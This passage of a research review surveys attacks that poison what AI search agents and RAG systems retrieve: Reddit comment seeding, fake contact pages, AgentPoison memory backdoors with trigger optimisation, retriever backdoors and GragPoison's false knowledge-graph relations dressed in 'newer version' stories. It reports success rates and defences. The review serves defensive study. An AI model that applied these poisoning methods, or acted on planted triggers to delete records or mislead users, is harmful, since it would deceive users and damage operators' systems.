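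The snippet test favors the attacker because GEOSTORM put the planted comment directly in the search snippet. In a real search, the comment would have to end up in that extract from a page that may be thousands of words long. A second test avoids this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the very end and up to three altered threads per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, and the product still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports once an altered thread had reached the agent. This result seems more convincing to me, although the planted text is also ten times as long, which gives a moderator more to notice.

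Neither test could include what happens between posting a comment and an agent reading it. The search rankings were real, but they were for the unaltered pages. No search engine had to index the new text or keep the page at the same rank, and no moderator could delete it. A busy subreddit may remove an advertisement within the hour, but Zhang and colleagues recall that one editor's hundreds of fake articles on Russian history survived on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current products. WARP's evidence level is *laboratory test*.

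For commercial agents, the team could only count citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited and 0.4% of those that OpenAI Deep Research cited. Gemini cited the same YouTube video, about cancelling a Comcast service, in its answers to 19 questions. The gap may mean that OpenAI's agent rarely reads such pages or that it reads them without citing them, and outside researchers can't tell which.

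### Tests on live assistants

Controlled attacks on real products are rare, mainly because researchers would have to mislead real users. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) avoided this by testing production search engines on live web pages in an isolated setting, where the researchers controlled every adversarial page. Their "preference manipulation attacks" use text on a web page to steer a model's choice between competing options. This reaches the level of *researchers' demonstration on a live product*, but the tests start after the model has received the attacker's text. According to the paper, a complete attack would also need ordinary search optimisation to get the page ranked.

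The security company Netcraft examined what AI assistants were already recommending, without planting any content of its own. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the company asked four assistants nearly 3,000 everyday questions about brands' web pages. Antipov's *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (2026), published that August, identifies the assistants as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and says the questions concerned the login pages of banks and large shops. The assistants produced 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. Netcraft reports that 1.7% of the answers (about 50) contained a malicious link, and that 0.28% of all links were malicious.

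Perplexity did worst. Copilot listed a page imitating the Wells Fargo login first among its links, and in another case an assistant described a fake Kohl's department store as the official one. A rate of 1.7% is low for any one user, but at the scale of these four services it could still mean a great many bad links.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that in a 2025 Netcraft test, 34% of the 131 web addresses that models suggested for 50 brands did not belong to the brand. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2026 one because the tests counted different things. The 2025 test counted any address outside the brand's control, and most of the wrong ones were unclaimed or parked domains that the models had hallucinated. The 2026 test counted live sites run by attackers, so each bad link was more dangerous even though the rate was lower.

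Netcraft's study design can't show how the links got into the answers. The company points to pages that fraudsters tailor for AI systems, but some of the sites may just have ranked well in ordinary search, in which case the assistants passed on an existing problem.

### Search spam, promotion and attack

Dark Sourcery's forgeries are much like the ones fraudsters used to pollute search results long before chatbots. ZeroFox, another security company, searched Bing for a travel company's contact details, and one of the first results was a PDF with false details on a University of Michigan file drive. Dozens of similar PDFs for other companies had appeared on the drive within a day.

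Someone looking at ten search results can compare them and may notice that an airline's supposed phone number is on a university's drive. A chatbot user gets one number in the chatbot's own words and may never visit the page it came from. With WARP, the attacker also doesn't have to get their own page to the top of the results, as a spammer does, because the attack uses a page that other people's contributions have already put there.

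Conventional spam techniques may also work less well on AI search systems. Antipov cites a Fudan University study which found that these systems screened out 99.78% of conventional search spam techniques, while techniques designed for AI search doubled the chance of manipulated text entering an answer. The second figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because double a very small chance is still small.

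Those newer techniques overlap with a legal trade called generative engine optimisation, in which companies write their pages so that AI systems will find and cite them. Research that Zhang and colleagues review suggests statistics, quotations and an authoritative tone all affect whether AI systems cite a page. A restaurant that puts such material on its own website is advertising. But Zhang and colleagues define an attack as successful when the report cites the altered page and names the chosen product, and that definition would also fit a publicist's Reddit comment about a real and good restaurant.

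Since the technique can't show where promotion ends, a better test is whether the text deceives people about a fact or about who wrote it. An owner who poses as a satisfied diner goes beyond promotion even if the food is excellent, and a fraudster who poses as a bank goes much further. Hidden orders to the model and links that write to an assistant's memory also go beyond promotion, because they act on the assistant without the user's knowledge. Political material is harder to classify because it may be false, or merely slanted and published in bulk. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* describes a report by NewsGuard, which rates news sites. The report treats seeding the web with propaganda as a way of exploiting chatbots and names a Russian network called Pravda.

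### How platforms and AI companies have responded

Google and OpenAI both rejected the reports on Dark Sourcery. According to Globes, Google classed misleading AI-generated information as "out of scope" for its security rewards programme. That rules out a reward for the researchers, but Google's search teams may still act on the false pages. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a reason to run many queries and report a rate, as Netcraft did. A false phone number that appears in only one of sixty answers still reaches people who may call it.

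Taking down false pages one at a time may not achieve much. Globes reports that thousands of new Dark Sourcery posts appear each day, and that the assistants still draw on archived copies of deleted ones. The problem also extends beyond false phone numbers. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shopping sites in AI-generated answers.

Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted replied that the matter was not theirs to deal with because nobody had breached their systems. They have a point about the breach, but the online shop with the kettles could secure its own assistant perfectly and still lose customers to a false number that a public chatbot found on a forum.

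After a draft of the WARP paper became public, volunteer moderators of several online communities reported planted text aimed at AI answers and changed how they moderate. A report from a forum on medical supplements prompted the WARP team to simulate an attack on 460 questions adapted from such forums. Co-STORM received the altered search result in only about a fifth of the runs, but it recommended a nonexistent compound in roughly half of those, or 10% of all its reports.

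Zhang and colleagues also tried automatic defences. Filtering out unnatural wording backfires because the planted text is more fluent than most writing on Reddit. Comparing an attacked report with a clean one on the same question reveals little, since adding one recommendation leaves the rest almost unchanged. Blocking all eight user-generated platforms stops the attack on those platforms. They say this makes the reports worse, though Co-STORM's quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 on their own measure. They argue, plausibly, that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and doesn't capture the loss of first-hand experience. Having a language model check every search result would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%. They calculate this increase but don't report how many planted texts the check would catch.

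Contact details should be easier to protect than restaurant tips, because the company publishes the correct ones. Kurir advises readers to check any number against the company's official site or app, and an assistant could do the same before it answers. But it would first have to identify the official site, which the assistants in Netcraft's test sometimes got wrong.

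## AgentPoison and attacks on embeddings

A retriever compares embeddings, so an attacker who knows the embedding model can search for wording that produces the embedding they want, even if the wording means little to a person. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used this to attack agents that work from saved examples.

Such an agent keeps a memory of past tasks. Each entry pairs a key, which is an earlier request or situation, with the solution the agent used. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the entries with the most similar keys, and the language model uses them as examples. The attacker plants a few entries that end in the action she wants, and each planted key contains a short phrase called the trigger. The agent retrieves the planted entries when a request contains the trigger and handles all other requests as usual. Security researchers call this hidden,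 conditional behaviour a backdoor.

### Moving a question with a trigger

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. A question lies at (1, 0), a clean entry at (0.9, 0.44) and a planted entry at (0, 1). The question's cosine similarity is 0.90 with the clean entry and 0 with the planted one, so the agent retrieves the clean entry. Adding the trigger moves the question to (0.2, 0.98). Its similarity with the clean entry drops to about 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.44 = 0.61 and with the planted entry rises to 0.98, so the agent retrieves the planted entry instead.

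The same trigger has to work for other questions too. If it moves a second question to (0.25, 0.97), that question has a similarity of 0.97 with the planted entry and retrieves it as well. The attacker therefore needs a phrase that carries every question into one small region where no clean entries lie. For a trigger $x$, a set $Q$ of sample questions and an embedding function $f$, Chen and colleagues write this as

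$$\min_x\ -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert f(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert f(q\oplus x)-\bar f(x)\rVert$$

Here $q\oplus x$ is a question with the trigger added, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that the clean entries form, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average embedding of the questions with the trigger. The first term has a minus sign, so minimising it pushes those questions away from the clean entries. The second term pulls them towards one another, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The trigger must also meet two constraints: the planted examples must make the attacker's action likely enough, and the question must read naturally enough with the trigger in it.

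The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time, without training any model. Both terms seem to matter. On a driving agent, retrieval succeeded 80% of the time with both terms, 57% without the first and 63% without the second.

### A driving agent and two others

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, and the attacker wanted a sudden stop. ReAct answers questions in several steps, and here she wanted a wrong or unhelpful answer. EHRAgent works with health records, and she wanted it to delete patient data. These are averages over two language models and two types of retriever:

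| Agent | Planted entries | Share of the memory | Every retrieved entry was a planted one | The attacker got the outcome she wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 20 of about 23,000 | 0.09% | 81% | 58% |
| ReAct | 4 of about 10,000 | 0.04% | 64% | 69% |
| EHRAgent | 2 of about 700 | 0.29% | 98% | 62% |

Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 81.2% for retrieval and 62.6% end to end across all three agents. Their abstract claims more than 80% success with less than 0.1% of entries poisoned, but the 80% figure is true only of retrieval, and the 0.1% figure is not true of EHRAgent. EHRAgent normally starts with four examples, but Chen and colleagues added 700 because nearly every attack they tried worked on a memory that small.

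The driving results are the most convincing. With GPT-3.5 and one of the retrievers, planted entries filled the results 80% of the time, and the agent then chose the sudden stop in 68.5% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives 55%, close to the measured end-to-end success rate of 57%. An attack counted as successful if the planned path over the next three seconds strayed too far from the correct one. Without the trigger, the agent's accuracy barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.1%. The test used 250 situations from a dataset, not a car on the road.

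ReAct's 69% is harder to trust. With LLaMA 3 and the same type of retriever, the agent repeated the attacker's reasoning in only 22.5% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet 72.3% of all runs counted as end-to-end attack successes. The agent got about half the questions wrong without an attack, so many of these successes were probably ordinary mistakes.

The planted entries are examples rather than orders, so the closest instruction status is *data only*. For the driving agent, they were real records of situations where stopping was the right decision, with the trigger added. The *data only* grade understates the danger, however, because an agent that imitates an example can take a harmful action without reading any instruction.

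### Passages close to many questions

AgentPoison changes the question as well as the memory. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, left the questions alone and looked for passages that would match a large number of them. They grouped sample questions by similarity and wrote one passage $a$ of 50 tokens for each group:

$$a=\underset{a'}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f_Q(q)\cdot f_T(a')$$

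The dot is the dot product, which the retriever uses to measure similarity. An attack succeeded on a question if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. Against Contriever, a widely studied open retriever, one passage succeeded on 84% of unseen questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and 50 passages succeeded on 99%. Passages optimised on Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance. Other retrievers were more resistant. Fifty passages succeeded on 19% of questions against one version of DPR, another open retriever, and exceeding 50% on every model took 500 passages.

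Much of this success depends on the length of the embeddings. A dot product multiplies the cosine of the angle between two embeddings by both of their lengths. No embedding can point towards every question, but a very long one can outscore those of passages that match the question better. When Zhong and colleagues switched Contriever to cosine similarity, which ignores length, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0%, but ordinary retrieval accuracy also fell, from 56.7% to 49.8%. Capping the length instead cut the attack's success rate to 0.6% and accuracy to 53.4%.

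AgentPoison works against retrievers that use cosine similarity, so cosine similarity doesn't stop every attack on embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine retrievers and found those using dot products more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. They also found Contriever unusually vulnerable, so its 99% figure is a poor guide to other retrievers.

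The GASLITE attack focuses on a single subject, such as Harry Potter. The attacker has a sample of questions about it but doesn't know which ones users will ask. This is more realistic than targeting questions known in advance. In one test, a single planted passage reached the top ten results for more than 65% of unseen questions on the subject. Reaching questions on all subjects at once took far more passages.

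### Backdoors trained into the retriever

An attacker can also tamper with the embedding model. This changes the retriever's weights, so unlike run-time poisoning, it persists even after every poisoned document is removed.

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, put grammar mistakes into a fifth of a retriever's training examples, in both the question and its correct passage, so the retriever learned to match questions containing mistakes with passages containing mistakes. They then planted 10,000 passages with errors in a collection of 21 million (0.048%). When a question contained grammar mistakes, at least one planted passage reached the top five results in 8.8% to 52.2% of cases, depending on the set of questions. For questions without mistakes, the rate stayed below 1.5%. Users make such mistakes by accident, so the attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger into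 their questions.

Controlling a fifth of the training data is difficult, but an attacker who trains and publishes a retriever controls all of it. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, studied a victim who downloads such a retriever and uses it to search a clean collection. In one version, the trigger was the word "how". When it appeared, the retriever favoured irrelevant passages, and the agent's answers lost 18.8 to 30.9 points on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100. On questions without the trigger, the score changed by less than 2 points. The agent wrote new searches as it worked, but each one included the user's original question and therefore the trigger.

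Triggers can be equally ordinary in programming. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes tests with trigger words such as "file" and "get", each found in 6% to 8% of queries. The backdoored retriever ranked planted code highly, and the language model then produced code with security flaws.

### Hiding a document without knowing the question

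All of these attacks promote a text or make retrieval worse in general. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, tried to make a particular document harder to find. Their attacker can add a few words to it, as a Wikipedia contributor or a Reddit commenter could, but doesn't know the retriever, the rest of the collection or the questions users will ask.

She has a language model guess some questions that the document might answer. Using an embedding model of her own, $g$, she looks for an altered document $d'$ that stays far from even the closest question on the subject:

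$$\min_{d'}\ \max_{X\in\mathcal{X}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(g(d'),g(X)\big)$$

$\mathcal{X}$ stands for all texts on the subject, including questions. The attacker can't test them all, so the software alternates between changing the added words to increase the distance and changing the guessed questions to reduce it. She hopes that a document moved away from its subject in her model will have moved away in other models too.

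Li and colleagues added ten tokens to each document that answered a test question, then measured how many of these documents still reached the top 25 results. On a retriever based on Qwen1.5, the average share fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. Most of the documents users could find before the attack were still findable, but the loss is notable for an attacker who knows so little. The attack had almost no effect on the newer Qwen3-Embedding, where 33.3% of the documents were in the top 50 before the attack and 32.9% after it.

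Reversing the method to promote an unrelated document barely worked, raising its rate of appearing in the top 50 from 0.2% to 0.6%. Hiding a document may be easier because the attacker only has to move it away from its subject, in any direction. Hiding one may also be harder to defend against, since filters that inspect retrieved passages never receive the hidden document.

### What the attacker needs

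AgentPoison, GASLITE and the passages of Zhong and colleagues all start from an embedding model that the attacker can examine. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this realistic because many products use open models. One of them, MiniLM-L6, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. If the operator uses a private model, the attacker has to optimise on a different one and hope the result transfers.

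Some attacks transfer to other retrievers better than others. The passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related model and never on other model families. They also failed completely against BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. AgentPoison's triggers transferred much better, including to a commercial OpenAI model, and did best between retrievers with similar training. One likely reason is that the question and the planted key contain the same unusual phrase, which should bring them closer together in almost any model.

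Odd-looking text can reveal an attack. Zhong and colleagues' passages are strings of unrelated words, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated them almost perfectly from Wikipedia text. Readable text makes the attack less successful. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed false statement, ten passages succeeded on 60% of questions instead of 98%. AgentPoison's triggers are short and some read fairly naturally, so filtering out unnatural questions only lowered the driving agent's end-to-end rate from 57% to 47%.

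The hardest part of AgentPoison may be getting the trigger into the question. An attacker who uses the agent can type it in, which could be dangerous on a shared health-records system where one user can delete other people's data. An ordinary user is unlikely to type an optimised phrase by chance, so to affect someone else's request the attacker would need another route, such as a form or document that the agent includes in its question. The system may also reword the question before it searches. Rewording made little difference to the attack on the driving agent, but it cut the attack's end-to-end success on EHRAgent from 58% to 17%. Chen and colleagues report this result only in their appendix.

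The attacker also has to get her entries into the memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that she might do this if an outside company hosts the memory or if the agent draws on an unverified source such as Wikipedia. A later attack, MINJA, plants entries through ordinary conversation instead.

### Exposed databases and poisoned databases

An attacker who can write directly to the vector database, where the system stores its embeddings, does not need to optimise a passage's wording. The similarity calculation does not check that an embedding belongs to the passage stored with it. In the two-dimensional example, the attacker could store a false passage under the embedding (1, 0), and it would match the original question perfectly without a trigger. Text filters would not flag a fluent passage, but an operator could catch the mismatch by recomputing the embedding from the text. A reranker that processes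 the passage's text might also rank it lower if its wording had little to do with the question.

A database is exposed if outsiders can reach it without permission. Outsiders who can only read it could leak its documents, while those who can also write to it could poison it. Finding a writable database on the internet shows only that poisoning is possible. Evidence that it happened would have to come from the records, such as entries the operator never added or embeddings that don't match their passages.

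The success rates for AgentPoison and the related attacks all come from researchers' experiments, so the evidence level is *laboratory test*. Ben-Tov and Sharif come closest to testing a live product, with a case study on a real-world system that uses an open retriever.

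## GragPoison and false relations in a knowledge graph

In the attacks described so far, the language model reads planted text in the attacker's own words. With GraphRAG, an answer may instead rest on a graph that a language model has built from the documents. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that PoisonedRAG was much less effective against GraphRAG. They then designed GragPoison, an attack that targets relations many questions depend on and plants false ones.

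GragPoison's texts make false claims but give no orders, so the instruction status is *data only*. The evidence level is *laboratory test*.

### PoisonedRAG on plain and graph-based RAG

PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by about 30 percentage points when Liang and colleagues moved it from plain RAG to GraphRAG:

| Question set | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 30.8 points |
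| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 29.0 points |

MuSiQue is a public set of questions that each require several linked facts. The team counted an attack as successful if it led to any wrong answer. Zou and colleagues counted only replies that contained the attacker's chosen answer, so the 97% they reported on Natural Questions can't be compared with the 88.4% here.

Some of the loss happens during indexing, when the language model may leave out the false relation or correct it using what it learned in training. The copied question at the start of a PoisonedRAG text probably doesn't help, since a question contains no fact to extract.

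A false relation that does enter the graph must then compete for space in the model's context. For a narrow question, GraphRAG compares the question's embedding with those of the entity descriptions and keeps the closest entities. It collects the relations attached to them and puts relations between two of the selected entities first. Among the others, it prefers relations leading to an entity that several of the selected ones share. It then sorts by combined degree:

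$$\mathrm{rank}(u,v)=\deg(u)+\deg(v)$$

Here $\deg(u)$ is the number of relations that entity $u$ has. GraphRAG takes relations from the top of the list until it reaches a limit.

These rules favour well-connected entities, while an ordinary planted passage tends to create poorly connected ones. *KEPo* (2026), which describes a later attack on GraphRAG, starts from the same problem and says that conventional poisoning leaves isolated pieces of graph that rank low in retrieval.

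More than half of the PoisonedRAG attacks still succeeded, so the graph gives only partial protection. This may be because a local search can still give the model the planted passage itself.

### Choosing a relation that many questions share

PoisonedRAG needs new text for every question, but in a graph, different questions often depend on the same relation. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with the computer worm Stuxnet. In a simplified version of their example, one person asks how to detect Stuxnet and another asks how to protect a network against it. Both answers depend on which technique the worm uses. If the graph records that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, which makes another program load the attacker's code, the system can follow that relation and then find ways to detect or prevent DLL injection. An attacker who diverts the system at the first relation can change both answers.

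The attacker starts with a list of target questions and works out which relations each one needs. She then looks for the smallest set of relations that covers the whole list. If $Q$ is the set of questions, $R$ the set of available relations and $Q_r$ the questions that depend on relation $r$, the problem is

$$\min_{S\subseteq R}\ |S|\quad\text{such that}\quad\bigcup_{r\in S}Q_r=Q$$

Mathematicians call this the set cover problem. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set of relations, so GragPoison uses a greedy one. It picks the relation that covers the most questions, crosses those questions off, and repeats until none are left. Suppose relation A covers questions 1 to 4, relation B covers 3 to 5, and relation C covers 5 and 6. The greedy method picks A and then C, so two false relations cover all six questions. It sometimes picks more relations than necessary, but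 for $n$ questions it never picks more than about $\ln n + 1$ times the minimum.

GragPoison's attacker can add documents but can't edit the graph directly, so she has to write text from which a language model she doesn't control will extract the relation she wants. *RAG Safety* (2025) studies a more powerful attacker, who can insert up to 20 false relations per question directly into an existing graph.

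### Adding a competing relation and a story

For each chosen relation, the attacker keeps the starting entity and links it to a false endpoint. In the Stuxnet example, she might claim that the worm now uses process hollowing, in which malware starts a harmless program and replaces its code.

The genuine relation is still in the graph, probably supported by more documents, and the model may receive both relations. GragPoison therefore embeds the false relation in a story that explains the change, such as newer versions of the worm having abandoned DLL injection. The story lets the indexing model record the false relation without treating it as a mistake, and gives the answering model a basis for choosing it over the genuine one. CorruptRAG similarly claimed that the correct sources were out of date.

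*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), describes an ablation in which Liang and colleagues removed parts of an attack one at a time. According to the thesis, the claim to be more recent seems to be the most important part of the attack's story. The thesis also tests a version of GragPoison.

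Much of the resulting answer may be accurate, since process hollowing is a real technique and the graph may contain genuine advice on detecting it. The two people asking about Stuxnet could both get sound, well-sourced advice about the wrong technique. A reader who checks the advice but not the link to Stuxnet would find no error.

### Raising the false relation's rank

The attacker also plants supporting relations, which raise the false endpoint's degree by connecting it to other entities. Suppose Stuxnet has 30 relations and process hollowing has 2, counting the planted one for both. The false relation's combined degree is 32. If GraphRAG's limit excludes relations below 35, the model never receives it. Five supporting relations raise the figure to 37 and bring it into the context. The false relation doesn't have to outrank the genuine one, because once the model has both, the story can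 lead it to choose the false one.

In the ablation, adding supporting relations raised attack success by 40 to 60%. This is consistent with the explanation that the false relations had been less effective because they ranked poorly. However, Liang and colleagues say that their later ablations assume an attacker who knows the graph. Such an attacker can see which entities need more links, while an outsider would have to guess from the documents she can read.

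### Results and the amount of text needed

GragPoison succeeded on 89.2% of the MuSiQue questions and 96.4% of the cyber-security questions when GPT-4o wrote the planted text. PoisonedRAG did about as well against plain RAG. Each relation planted by GragPoison affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions.

An attack that uses one relation for several questions should also need less text. The abstract of *GraphRAG under Fire* claims that GragPoison uses less than 68% of the baseline's text, while the introduction claims that it uses 68% less. These are very different claims, and the results with GPT-4o support only the first, on one question set:

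| Question set | Baseline, tokens per question | GragPoison, tokens per question | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 148.3 | 122.3 | 18% |
| Geographic | 154.2 | 104.7 | 32% |
| Medical | 164.8 | 133.0 | 19% |
| Cyber-security | 138.4 | 116.5 | 16% |

GragPoison used 67.9% as much text as the baseline on the geographic questions and between 81% and 84% as much on the other three sets. The reduction is small for an attack that covers two or three questions at a time, presumably because each false relation also needs a story and supporting relations. A rough calculation from these figures gives 240 to 450 tokens per planted relation.

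*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) provides separate evidence that attackers can exploit shared structure in a graph. Its attack affected between 3.41 and 6.00 questions per change, compared with 0.32 to 1.36 for PoisonedRAG. In the most efficient case, on the graph system HippoRAG2, 49 changes among 311,419 stored structures gave a 94% success rate. Microsoft's GraphRAG stores far fewer structures, and the attack changed almost 5% of them, which might be much harder to hide.

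### Text and graph attacks on building regulations

Liang and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with an attack they designed to beat it. Yingyan He compared versions of both attacks on LightRAG, an open-source program that neither attack's developers had built. LightRAG retrieves original passages together with material from a graph. The collection was official guidance on UK building regulations, which LightRAG split into 850 passages. It extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

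Most of the 150 questions asked for a specific value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attacker could plant five passages per question. An attack on a question counted as successful only if the answers in at least two of its three runs contained the attacker's value and no correct value.

Before running any attack, Yingyan He registered a prediction that the graph attack would do better than the text attack. The graph attack succeeded on 22 questions and the text attack on 33. Only the text attack worked on 20 questions, and only the graph attack worked on 9. Given how many hypotheses the thesis tested, this gap isn't large enough to establish that text attacks are stronger, but it doesn't support the prediction.

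Both rates are also far below those in *GraphRAG under Fire*, partly because that paper defines success more loosely. After the text attack, the correct value was missing from about 60% of answers, but only about a quarter of answers had the attacker's value in its place. For the graph attack, the figures were about 51% and 17%. Under the paper's looser definition, both attacks would look two or three times as successful.

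The thesis also left out what may be GragPoison's most useful feature, planted passages that claim to be more recent. The thesis's passages instead claimed that a different rule applied in certain situations. Yingyan He made this change to isolate the effect of attacking the graph, so the test doesn't fully replicate GragPoison.

A small separate test suggests how much the missing claim could matter. The thesis planted fake notices of a 2026 amendment, each changing one value. All 18 answers repeated the false value and claimed that it had replaced the original. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, then said that a new amendment had changed it to 900 mm. Such answers didn't count as successful attacks because they still contained the correct value, but a builder who followed this one would use the wrong width. The test covered only three provisions, so it can't give a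 reliable rate.

One result raises doubts about whether the graph protects against PoisonedRAG. In the thesis, Yingyan He reran the text attack with LightRAG's graph search switched off. Of the answers to the 75 targeted questions, 53 were fully correct, so at most 29% can have lacked the correct value. With graph search on, 60% of the answers to the same questions lacked it. Liang and colleagues found the opposite. But the test without graph search was run only once, and Yingyan He draws no conclusion from it about what the graph adds. LightRAG also puts original passages into the context alongside the graph, so a planted passage can reach the model even if extraction misses it.

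### Defences for knowledge graphs

The most effective defence that Liang and colleagues tested was to label each text in the collection with its source's credibility, which cut GragPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. Yingyan He points out that the system still retrieves the labelled text and the model can still base its answer on it.

Filters based on wording do much worse, at least against a related attack. *Hop-Decayed Influence* reports that over 99% of its attacks got past a perplexity filter and a similar share survived paraphrasing. GragPoison should also be hard to catch with these defenses, since a reworded question still depends on the same relation.

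A defence can instead check the graph material that the system retrieves. Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, split a multi-step question into its steps and look for inconsistencies at each one. Their software removes suspicious entities and relations, then adds back the minimum evidence needed to answer. They report that it recovers a large part of the lost performance. GragPoison's story about a recent change could be hard for it to detect, since the story is meant to make two conflicting relations seem consistent.

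The thesis tested three defences separately and together, using the graph attack on 72 questions and leaving another 78 unpoisoned:

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Unpoisoned questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Check against a table of official values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
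| Check of each sentence against its cited evidence | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The check against official values made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half of the benchmark, and the planted passages mostly claimed that a rule applied elsewhere, which can't be checked against a table of numbers. The check also removed only relations from the graph and left the planted passages in the model's context.

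The sentence check reduced successful attacks by refusing to answer. It used a separate model to decide whether the cited evidence supported each sentence, and withheld the answer if the model couldn't confirm that it did. The model never found a contradiction. With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only a fifth of the poisoned questions. The source filter was far more useful than this combination, but an operator who looked only at the attack success rate would choose the combination.

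Asking the model how confident it is would not have helped much either. In a separate run with the text attack, the model gave 75% of its answers the top confidence rating. Of those answers, 62% were correct, compared with 91% of its top-rated answers on the clean collection.

The source filter uses a list of approved documents and their hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change if a file is altered. It kept every planted passage out of the model's context, yet a few attacks still succeeded. For two of the questions where this happened, Yingyan He recorded everything the model received. The false claim was in the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which LightRAG had generated from the planted documents during indexing. The filter couldn't check these descriptions because they don't record which document they came from.

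The same gap let genuine information through. The thesis tested this with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 when the amendment was in the collection and on the approved list. When the amendment was in the collection but not on the list, the filter blocked its passages, but the system still answered 17 correctly. The amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace for 16 questions, and for 14 of those it had reached the model through the graph.

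This is convenient when the document is genuine, but it also makes filtering at query time too late. The thesis recommends checking documents before indexing. For the online shop, that would mean deciding whether customer reviews belong in the graph at all.

### Shared relations and fixed questions

GragPoison saves effort only if the target questions share relations. Of the 143 building-regulation questions that both attacks could target, 60 shared an entity with another target. On those 60, the graph attack succeeded 9 times and the text attack 11 times. On the other 83, the graph attack succeeded 13 times and the text attack 20 times. These results are consistent with sharing helping the graph attack, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

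Questions on a narrow subject may often depend on the same relation. In the online shop, customers could ask about refunds, exchanges and late returns, and most of the answers would depend on one returns period. An attacker who changed that relation might affect questions she had never thought of. The published success rates don't show how often this would happen, because Liang and colleagues measured them on a fixed set of questions that the attacker knew.

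They also built the graphs for the experiment. In a company's graph, dozens of documents may support the genuine relation. The operator may not index a new document for weeks, but a false relation that gets in could remain for just as long. An attacker may be able to plant false relations faster in agents that store their memory as a graph. *ShadowMerge* (2026) adapts GragPoison to such agents for comparison with its own attack, replacing each planted document with an ordinary memory entry. This version uses one entry for the false relation and up to three to support it.

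GragPoison always adds new text, as *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) points out, so an operator has a chance to reject the document before indexing it. That paper's own attacks, TKPA and UKPA, instead change a few words in the source text. A check only for unfamiliar documents would miss such a change in an approved file, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would reveal it.

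## Small text edits that distort a knowledge graph

By changing a few words in text that the operator already trusts, an attacker can cause the language model to build a distorted graph during indexing. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, by a team at Fudan University and Ajou University, describes two such attacks. The Targeted Knowledge Poisoning Attack (TKPA) changes the answers to chosen questions. The Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack (UKPA) breaks up the graph so that answers get worse in general. Neither attack gives the model instructions, so the instruction status is *data only*.

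### How one word can move a relation

Suppose the online shop's collection contains the sentence "Norden designed the Arlo kettle, and after complaints it recalled the model in May." The indexing model would probably extract two relations: Norden designed the kettle, and Norden recalled the kettle. To extract the second correctly, the indexing model has to resolve the pronoun "it" to Norden.

If someone changes "it" to "the company involved", most readers will still assume that Norden recalled the kettle. The indexing model may instead create a new entity called "the company involved" and attach the recall to that, so the graph no longer links Norden to the recall. If someone changes "it" to "the importer", the graph links the recall to a different company.

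Small changes to names can do similar damage. GraphRAG merges entities only when their names match exactly, so "Norden" in one passage and "Norden Ltd" in the next can become two companies in the graph, each with some of the facts.

### TKPA and the choice of passages

TKPA starts from a question and picks an entity that the answer depends on. The entity may belong to several communities in the graph, so the attacker gives each one a vulnerability score:

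$$V=\frac{(1+D)(1+C)}{\log(1+T)}$$

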